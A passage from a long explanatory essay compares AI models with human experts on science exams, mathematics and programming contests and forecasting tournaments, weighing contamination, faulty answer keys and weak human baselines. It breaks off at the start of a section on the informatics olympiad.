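The GPQA paper allowed about 15 minutes for each expert check when estimating the cost of such a dataset. Models answer faster but write far more. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took about 66 seconds per question and used some 7,700 tokens, which is several thousand words of working. Few people could write that much in 15 minutes, let alone check it. The baselines therefore show how experts do in a short sitting, not how they would do with a day per question.

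The multiple-choice format probably explains little of the gap and may hide part of it. If people guess at random among the four options when they don't know an answer, someone who knows a share *k* of the answers scores *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). Scores of 69.7% and 96.3% then correspond to knowing about 60% and 95% of the answers, a gap of 35 points rather than 27.

A model could also exploit clues in the options that people miss. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose answers without seeing the questions. It got 39% on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam where guessing earns 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing earns 10%. They note that GPQA's makers took explicit measures against such shortcuts. But the small model got 34% without the questions on SuperGPQA, an expansion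 of GPQA that other researchers made with help from a language model, where guessing earns 10%. Chandak and colleagues also found that benchmarks that look nearly solved in multiple-choice form leave more room for improvement when models must produce the answer themselves. Experts would presumably score lower without options too.

### Leaked questions and wrong answers

Contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers appeared in the training data, is harder to rule out because GPQA is public. There is strong evidence that MMLU is contaminated. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models with a method designed to detect memorised questions, which flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions on average. Putting the questions in an indirect form lowered accuracy in law and in ethics by 20 points. MMLU is older than GPQA and takes many questions from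 published exams, so the 72.5% figure does not apply directly to GPQA.

The best evidence against contamination in GPQA comes from comparing it with questions that no model could have seen. *The Metanym Game* (2026) compared twelve models' scores on GPQA Diamond with their scores on a test that generates new questions each time, and found a correlation of 0.98. The ranking of models on GPQA therefore reflects a real difference in ability, but the scores could still be inflated, because the correlation would be unchanged if contamination raised every model's score by the same amount. If newer and larger models had seen more of the answers, Diamond would overstate how fast models are improving.

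Mistakes in the answer key matter here too, because a model can lose points for correct answers. On the unfiltered collection, up to 26% of questions may have been faulty, since experts agreed with the key on 74% once recognised mistakes were discounted. Diamond's share should be much smaller. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched the answers of 114 models for questions where the strongest models converge on an answer that differs from the key, and flagged six of 165 Diamond questions, or about 4%. One asks which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry, and the strong models chose a different molecule from the one in the key. The researchers counted all six as false alarms, because they assumed that GPQA's expert-checked key was right and had no reliable way for non-experts to settle the disagreements.

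A less reliable source, the unsigned Daily News summary *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, gives a higher figure. It describes an audit that found faults in up to 12% of questions across GPQA, MMLU-Pro and a third benchmark, and reports that the top models scored around 98% once the auditor had cleaned the questions. The summary does not name the auditor or give a separate figure for Diamond.

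These estimates limit what the top score of 96.3% can show. If 10% of Diamond's answers were wrong, a model that always reasoned correctly would score 90%. To reach 96.3%, it would have to agree with the wrong answer on more than six in ten of the faulty questions. That could happen if it had seen the answer key or learned to predict question writers' mistakes, such as obvious typing errors or common misconceptions. If only 4% were wrong, correct reasoning alone would get a model to 96%. In either case, GPQA can no longer distinguish a model that is as good as a careful specialist from one that is better, because too few sound questions remain on which the better model could score higher.

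Knowing more subfields within each science and making fewer careless mistakes would be enough to give models their lead over the experts, even without contamination. GPQA is therefore good evidence that models match careful specialists across three sciences, a level well above the average expert's, but little evidence that they reason better than those specialists at their best.

### Testing virologists on their own specialties

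The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) removes some of these doubts by giving each expert questions from their own specialty. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it with the Center for AI Safety to measure how well models can troubleshoot laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. They averaged almost six years of graduate-level research experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the developers removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

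To set the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they said they knew best. The virologists could use the internet, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. They averaged 22.1%.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of virologists it outscored on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
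| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |

This is a much harder standard than GPQA's, because a model gets no advantage from knowing other sciences or other parts of virology. It also shows how individuals did, not only their average. Even o3 lost to about 6% of the virologists, so it did not beat the best single expert. A model could still have an advantage from broader knowledge within a specialty, since the virologists chose their own specialties and even a strong expert may not have met every problem in theirs.

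SecureBio attributes the result to "the wisdom of the crowd". Each answer in the key is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. A model trained on papers, patents and forum posts by hundreds of specialists may reproduce it better than any one of them. On this view, the model's advantage comes from averaging out individual errors, and a group of virologists who could confer might do much better than 22%.

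Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. That was months before o1, and SecureBio stresses that AI's lead did not come from reasoning models. So models that owed little to outcome-directed training could already beat most specialists in their own specialties. This is evidence against the simplest form of the ceiling claim, that imitation cannot take a model past the average expert, but not against a ceiling at the level of the expert consensus.

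Later results are similar. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models ten times on each of eight biology benchmarks. On the virology test's text-only questions, the top score more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts. The test has changed since SecureBio first described it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions, 107 of which need no image, and reports that experts scored 21.1% on those 107.

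SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which different models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. The test grades answers against the experts' opinion, so someone would have to do the experiment to find out whether the models or the experts were right.

### An exam that no one person could pass

Humanity's Last Exam is extremely broad, with 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. The questions range from the number of tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports to the translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and described the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, so someone who could answer all of those and nothing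 else would score about 41%. An expert on one of the smaller subjects might get 1%.

The published article does not compare the models' scores with a human score, and it is hard to see what a useful human score would be. Any individual would do badly, so beating individuals would show only breadth. Taking the best human answer to each question would give a score of about 100%, because the person who wrote the question knew the answer. A model could at best tie that score. A perfect score would be remarkable, but it would not require reasoning that was beyond every contributor.

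Low scores on the exam are also hard to interpret, because its makers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models to human reviewers. Early scores were therefore bound to be low, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8%. The original preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), called it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of that year. The highest score in the January 2026 article is 25.3%, for GPT-5, which is several generations behind today's best models.

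Many of the exam's answers are also doubtful. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* cites researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI for science, who concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. After a later revision corrected faulty questions and answers, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on those items, which suggests that they had been trying to solve the problems and had not memorised the original key. The developers also keep a private set of questions to check for memorisation.

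The exam could be a better test of reasoning if its knowledge questions were scored separately. Artificial Analysis now runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. A model that did well only on the knowledge half would be scoring well because of its broad knowledge. Strong results on the reasoning half would be more interesting, but would still have to be compared with a baseline from human specialists in each subject.

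### What a fair comparison needs

Weak baselines are also common outside these three exams. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often use them to claim "super-human" performance. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found similar problems when it tried to place people and models on one scale. Some baselines came from thousands of crowd workers and others from a handful of experts, with different time limits, incentives and tools, and most of its groups of people had only two to four scores.

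*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers disclose how many people they tested, those people's qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. OpenAI's announcement of o1 falls short of this, since it describes the people who took Diamond only as experts with PhDs.

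Better reporting would make a win easier to trust, but would not show whether the win came from breadth or reasoning. To show that, a test would need questions that had never been public and whose answers people could verify independently. The experts would have to come from the exact subfield of each question and have had no part in choosing it. They would need the relevant facts in front of them and enough time to catch their own slips. If a model still beat the best of them, the experts' missing knowledge or carelessness could not explain it. The virology test meets some of these conditions, since it matched people to their specialties and let them search the internet, but its answers rest on expert agreement.

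Nobody is likely to run such a test on GPQA, because models now get too few of its questions wrong. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated". The article recommends that new benchmarks drop at least one feature of the old ones, such as text-only questions, tasks that take a person a few hours at most, or the assumption that human experts can do the tasks.

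## Comparing models with pooled experts

Most of the experts who took the science exams answered alone. If models beat them only through breadth, a group of specialists who together know as much as a model should match it. Pooling the group's answers also cancels some individual mistakes, which removes the advantage a model gets from denoising. If a model still beat a group that had the right specialists and enough time, it would probably be reasoning better than the group's members.

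### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is a set of about 300 original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in 2024. They range from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge even Fields Medal winners, and no single mathematician knows all the branches they cover. In 2025 Epoch AI wanted a human baseline that measured reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so it held a competition at MIT with problems that needed less background or suited the participants.

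About forty people entered, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and specialists with advanced training, and competed for prizes of up to $1,000. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Seven were general problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact outsiders. Epoch AI compared them with OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, which was then the best model on FrontierMath and had one attempt at each problem.

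| Who answered | All 23 problems | The 8 problems needing at most undergraduate background |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 50% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 50% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 75% |

The model solved five problems, while the average team solved between four and five and all eight teams together solved eight. At least one team solved each of the model's five problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. On these results, the models matched a typical team but fell well short of a score that takes the best human answer to each question.

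One objection is that the 35% favors the humans, because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight teams solved it, while the model got only one attempt. This is like reporting pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, for the humans alone. Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. If every team had a 19% chance on every problem, and the teams succeeded or failed independently, at least one would solve about 1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 81% of the problems. The real figure was much lower because the teams tended to solve the same easier problems. Even so, some of the rise from 19% to 35% must come from having eight tries, and a model with eight tries would probably gain too.

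However, none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields, so pooling their answers added missing knowledge, such as topology, as well as more chances to get lucky. The average team's score of 19% therefore underestimates what a fully staffed team could do, and the combined 35% overestimates it. Epoch AI put the figure at 20–30%, which makes o4-mini roughly level with such a team. A cleaner test would give the model eight attempts and put a specialist from each field on every team.

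The competition also provides little evidence about the advanced fields. o4-mini solved about four of the eight problems that needed the least background and about one of the other fifteen, and all the teams together solved only about two of those fifteen. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the problems where specialist knowledge mattered least. The model tied with the average team on those, which is some evidence that its ability went beyond breadth of knowledge, although eight problems is a very small sample.

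Lack of time probably limited the humans' performance. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours, or just under one per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. Participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5–20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought that people might do substantially better with more time, and cited work on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI levelled off.

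### FrontierMath scores since then

The competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by difficulty to estimate how the teams would have done on the full set. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined teams' score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, compared with its measured score of 19% on the full benchmark, so the human figures may also be too high. Epoch AI settled on a human baseline of 30–50% and expected models to clearly exceed it by the end of 2025.

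Models are now far above that range. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally difficult problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but special access cannot explain the Tier 4 scores of Anthropic's models, which range from 73% to 88% in OpenAI's own comparison.

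These scores and the 2025 human scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed problems after an audit found errors in 42% of the test. At that rate, about ten of the 23 competition problems would have had errors, and both the teams and the model may have lost points for right answers. Scores rose across the board on the corrected version, so some of the models' apparent progress since 2025 comes from the corrections.

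Epoch AI does not appear to have repeated the human competition. Its project list, *AI in math*, has no new human baseline among the entries from October 2025 to September 2026. If today's models did as well on the 23 competition problems as on the main set, they would solve about 20, whereas forty people working in teams solved eight in total. Breadth of knowledge would be a poor explanation for that lead, because Epoch AI chose the problems to suit the people. The short time limit and the faulty problems might explain much of it, but only a new competition with longer sessions could show how much.

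The closest later test uses problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a program that runs Astra with additional steps, solved nine. At least one system solved each problem, so the pooled systems tied with the people who already had the answers. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a tie was the best possible result. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that Astra solved only 3% of the 68 open problems they selected.

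### Teams of forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid two weaknesses of the mathematics competition. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so models cannot have seen them in training, and the organisers can pool people and models in the same way. The forecasting website Metaculus (2026) has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots, each a program that searches for news and prompts one or more language models for a probability. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

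Metaculus chooses the professionals for their forecasting records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It picks the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't be picked because it was lucky on the questions used to compare the teams. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numerical ones. The bot team is therefore compared with the professionals' pooled forecast.

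If the event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_pros),

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to the event. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. A score of −20 is what the bots would get if they gave 41% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
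|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not show that they are exactly equal. In spring, with 99 questions, the plausible range ran from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

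The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. The bots nearly tied the professionals as a team partly because pooling helped them. In spring, the best bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots came closer to a tie. Pooling probably added less to the professionals, because Metaculus let them see one another's forecasts and discuss each question over three days. Each professional's forecast already reflected some of what the others knew, so the individual rankings did not compare bots with people working alone.

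A larger team can do worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. Condorcet's theorem guarantees steady gains from adding voters only when they are equally competent, and adding many weak forecasters moves the median away from the best forecasters' predictions.

A second comparison gives a similar result with weaker human data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026, the difference between the best systems and the superforecasters' median was not statistically significant. The top system, from Cassi AI, was ahead of that median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, which call for more judgement than extending a series of economic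 data. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems that answered different questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

A tie with ten pooled professionals is a much higher standard than beating the average expert, and the bots reached it on questions whose answers they could not have memorised. But it is not evidence that the bots reason better than the professionals. A tie is also hard to interpret because some events are close to unpredictable. If both teams have used most of the information in the available news, a better reasoner could gain only a small lead.

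### Putting people and models on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to combine many such comparisons into one. It started from the Rosetta Stone scale, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built to compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. The method assumes that one general ability underlies all tasks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen to best reproduce the known scores. In the simplest scale of this kind, a model with capability *C* scores 1/(1 + e^(*D* − *C*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, so it scores 50% when *C* = *D*.

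The Lab then entered groups of people as though they were models, using human scores from published studies.

| Group or model | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

By this measure, GPT-5, the strongest model in the database, scored higher than individual experts and almost as high as a committee of them. On the simplest scale, for a benchmark of difficulty 2.54, domain experts would score 50%, GPT-5 57%, the committee 61% and top performers 88%.

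Most of the human numbers come from two to four scores each, and some of those scores are doubtful. The committee's position comes from two scores. One is the 35% from the FrontierMath competition, which counts every problem that any team solved, so it is not the score of a committee working together. The other is 79.6%, the rate at which human experts agreed with one another on a finance benchmark. The top performers' position comes from two people, the best player on the GeoBench benchmark and the Olympiad gold medallist who scored 90% on MATH. The Lab lists that 90% under the hardest level of MATH, although the medallist earned it on problems from all levels, so the listing probably places top performers too high. One of the domain experts' scores, on MMLU, is an estimate by the benchmark's makers.

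The scale also doesn't separate a model's breadth from its skill in each field. On GPQA Diamond, the Lab counts PhD-level scientists as domain experts when they answer questions in their own field and as skilled generalists otherwise. The same chemist can therefore be at 2.54 on chemistry and 1.54 on physics. A model gets a single number across all fields, so its lead over a domain expert cannot show whether it reasons better than a chemist about chemistry.

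The assumption of a single difficulty scale fails when the tests include common sense. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer an everyday question about space or time, but a model may solve only the chemistry problem. The Lab therefore left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks. When it put them back, the method rated average humans above domain experts because it estimates difficulty mostly from models' results. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, while average humans had taken many tests that are easy for people but hard for models, so the method gave the average humans high ability scores.

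The Lab forecast that models would reach the top performers' level around October 2027, but warned that the human data were sparse. One reader objected that average people and experts were clearly still employable, so models could not have passed them in any ordinary sense. The Lab replied that the comparison covers only closed-ended technical tasks under time limits, and said it was working on a version with several scales.

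## Programming and mathematics contests

Programming contests compare models with the best single expert more directly than exams or forecasting tournaments do. The strongest competitors in the world attempt the same new problems at the same time, and a computer checks their programs against hidden tests. The syllabus is also narrow enough for one person to learn, so knowing many subjects should help a model much less than it does on a science exam.

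### What a Codeforces rating measures

Codeforces is a website that holds regular programming contests and has about 170,000 active users. Competitors write programs that must give the right output on every hidden test, within limits on running time and memory. Each competitor has a rating, which works much like a chess rating. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

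1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A competitor rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of beating them, and a lead of 400 points raises that to 91%. Problems are rated on the same scale, so a competitor rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. Division 1 contests, the hardest, are for people rated 1900 or above.

Developers estimate a model's rating by simulating past contests. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI used twelve contests from late 2023 and 2024, all more recent than the model's training data. It allowed ten submissions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. In real contests, people score more for solving a problem sooner, which would favour a model that can work on every problem at once. OpenAI therefore gave the model the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the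 same number of failed tries. It then calculated the model's rank in each contest and found the rating that best fitted those ranks.

OpenAI's o3 wrote more than a thousand programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function chose the ten to submit. On one problem rated 2600, only 6 of 1,162 programs were correct. Ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function's second choice passed.

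An early version of o3 reached 2724 under these rules, which would have put it among the top 200 active competitors. GPT-4o had scored 808 and o1 1673. The very best competitors were still well ahead of o3 and solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached a rating of 3455 without tools, according to a post by the Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model attempted each of 222 problems once. The problems were from April to October 2025, and all were rated above 1500. By the formula, a competitor rated 3455 would finish ahead of one rated 2724 more than 98% of the time. Only a few people have higher ratings. Kevin114514, who was rated 3659 before winning a Division 1 contest in November 2026, would finish ahead of a 3455-rated competitor about 76% of the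 time.

### LiveCodeBench Pro's split by type of problem

A single rating cannot show whether a model succeeds because it knows more techniques, makes fewer coding mistakes or has better ideas. The most thorough attempt to separate these explanations is *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the main university and school olympiads, and other contests while the contests were running, before anyone had posted a solution. Olympiad medallists tagged each problem by the skills it needs, and the researchers grouped the tags into three types.

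| Type | What a solver needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-heavy | A known technique, coded correctly | Find the fewest changes that make one binary string appear inside another |
| Logic-heavy | A long, careful derivation | Count the ways to divide numbers into groups without exceeding a limit on their total spread |
| Observation-heavy | One insight that makes the problem short | Decide who wins a game in which two players take turns recolouring cells |

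In the recolouring game, the player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the two players have equally many, the result depends only on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate. A competitor who calculates the outcomes for short stretches will find that they eventually repeat every 34 cells, and can then write the program in about twenty lines. Long experience with standard techniques is little help to a competitor who misses this pattern.

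Zheng and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem and didn't let it run code or search the web. Their ratings also corrected for problem difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers", a way of scanning a list, and 37% of those on segment trees, a structure for answering questions about ranges of numbers. But the segment tree problems were much harder, so the model's rating was higher on them (2495) than on the two-pointer problems (1923).

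| Model | Rating | Easy problems (up to 2000) | Medium (2000–3000) | Hard (above 3000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high setting | 2116 | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1992 | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 1777 | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1442 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 592 | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |

The best model's rating put it in the top 1.5% of human competitors, but it reached grandmaster level, one of the site's highest ranks, only in combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming (solving a problem by building up from smaller versions of it). On most kinds of problem that depend on new insights, including game theory, most models had ratings below 1500. People's ratings varied less from one kind of problem to another. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models did well on knowledge-heavy problems because the standard code for them appears word for word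 in the training data, while new insights have to be worked out. A model that knew more than people but reasoned no better would show this pattern.

The experts also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's failures included 34 more with a wrong algorithm, but 25 fewer with the right idea and a logical bug in the code. They also included 45 more programs that failed even the worked examples in the problem statement. People can test their programs on those examples before submitting, but o3-mini could not run code.

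To find out what else might explain the high ratings OpenAI had reported, Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini more attempts. At its medium setting, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Some of the largest gains were in game theory and greedy problems, where a lucky guess about the pattern can be enough. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with repeated attempts and tools. Zheng and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools, which let a model fix errors, test a fast program against a slow but reliable one, and look for patterns in small cases. They concluded that high scores seemed to come largely from "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning".

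Part of this verdict is weaker than it looks. The 0% score on hard problems is little evidence of a special weakness, because a person rated 2116 would have about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a smaller chance with harder ones. The researchers' claim about the role of tools was a conjecture, since they did not rerun the whole benchmark with tools. They also note that some developers assume models type infinitely fast, which can add 200–300 points to a rating, so different methods may account for some of the gap. Contestants compile and run their own programs, so a test without tools puts models at a disadvantage.

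Comparing failed submissions gives stronger evidence. In early 2025, a model was better than a person with about the same rating at writing correct code, but worse at finding the right idea.

### How far later models have overturned the verdict

Later scores on the same benchmark are much higher, but nobody seems to have repeated the analysis by problem type. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report that with one attempt per problem, GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 78.2%. These are overall figures, so either model could still be weakest on observation-heavy problems.

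Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating is harder to reconcile with the 2025 verdict. It scored 3455 with one attempt per problem and, according to the forum post, no tools. Under similar conditions the year before, o4-mini had reached 2116. Extra submissions and running code cannot explain a gain of more than 1,300 points if the model had neither. However, one attempt may include a lot of internal search. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes an earlier Deep Think system in which several agents each proposed a solution and then improved it using all the agents' attempts. The 3455 and 2116 ratings also came from different sets of problems.

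The clearest evidence on observation-heavy problems comes from single cases. The Chinese outlet 网易, in *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), reported a test on a game-theory problem from a Codeforces contest held five days earlier, on 21 November. Each player has pieces of various sizes and can use one to attack an opponent's piece. The smaller piece is eliminated, or both if they are equal. The solver must work out who wins with best play when there are far too many pieces to try every move. Of 519 competitors, only Kevin114514 solved it, 109 minutes into a two-hour contest. The second- and third-place finishers tried and failed.

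GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half, both without internet access. Both found the same rule. The player whose largest piece is bigger wins, and if those are equal, the player with more pieces of that size wins. Only a tie on both comparisons needs further analysis. Claude Opus 5.5, with its tools switched off, returned no solution, only a guess and a request to run a small program to check it.

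The 2025 models did worst on this kind of problem. But it is only one problem, and the models worked on nothing else, while the people had two hours to solve seven problems. The testers also did not submit the programs to Codeforces. They checked small cases against a slow, reliable program, but on large cases they checked only that the two models agreed, which would miss a mistake that both made.

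### Results from live contests

The problems in a live contest are new to everyone, which rules out contamination. The table lists the best-documented results in which an AI system outscored every human competitor.

| Contest | AI system | AI's result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI's | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division, July 2026 | OpenAI's | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
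| International Olympiad in Informatics, August 2026 | NVIDIA's | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three, with one computer per team. At the 2025 finals, 139 teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI's system had the same time limit and received the problems in the same format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI said the system solved all twelve problems, eleven on the first try and the hardest on the ninth. The system used GPT-5 and an experimental model, neither trained specifically for the contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, which would have placed it second.

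Both systems solved a problem that no human team did. It asked how to set a network of ducts, each open, closed or partly open, to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Lin and Cheng explain that Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, a number for how strongly to favour it. For any fixed priorities, dynamic programming finds the best duct settings. Gemini then used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to turn the problem into a search for the priorities that constrain the flow most. These lie at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, so a search that repeatedly discards part of the range finds them quickly.

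Strong competitors would know most of these techniques. The hard part was seeing how to combine them, and no team did so in five hours. Finding the combination looks more like reasoning than breadth of knowledge, although any finalist could presumably follow the solution a few days later. The ICPC confirmed that Google's submitted solutions were correct, but it did not check the system that produced them.

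AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, sets a higher human standard. For the algorithm division of its annual finals, it invites the twelve people with the best results in its hardest regular contests of the previous year. The 2026 finals also included an AI agent from OpenAI, which sponsored the event. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth 8,300 points in total and a special prize for anyone who could beat the AI and come first. Nobody won the prize. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the AI solved all five problems and that no person solved more than three. None of the twelve finalists solved problem C or E.

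After two hours, the AI had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, and it solved D only after about three hours. The programmer Psyho, who had beaten an OpenAI model in the other division a year earlier, described AtCoder's problems as very demanding to think through but relatively easy to code. A system whose main advantage was precise coding should have gained little on such problems. This result is the strongest evidence that LiveCodeBench Pro's conclusion does not describe the best current systems, though no one has updated the benchmark's ratings by problem type.

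In AtCoder's other division, for heuristic problems, competitors try to get the highest score they can on tasks with no known perfect answer. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system also won this division, on a problem that the organisers had chosen to favour people. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. In a separate four-hour AtCoder contest, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people with an algorithm that outperformed the one the problem setters had intended. These contests leave more room for an AI to surpass people, because the setters' own solution does not cap the score.

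The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has a maximum score. In 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu became the first AI systems to get full marks, according to an AFP story in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهزم أصعب اختبار رياضيات في العالم* (2026). A small group of contestants had also earned full marks each year, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT in *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026). The result shows that these models can match the best school-age mathematicians in the world on a six-problem exam, but the exam has no harder problems on which they could outperform them.

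### How many candidates raised the score at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. Contestants solve six problems over two five-hour days and can make up to 50 submissions per problem. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, so an incomplete or slow program can still earn partial credit. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask across all their submissions.

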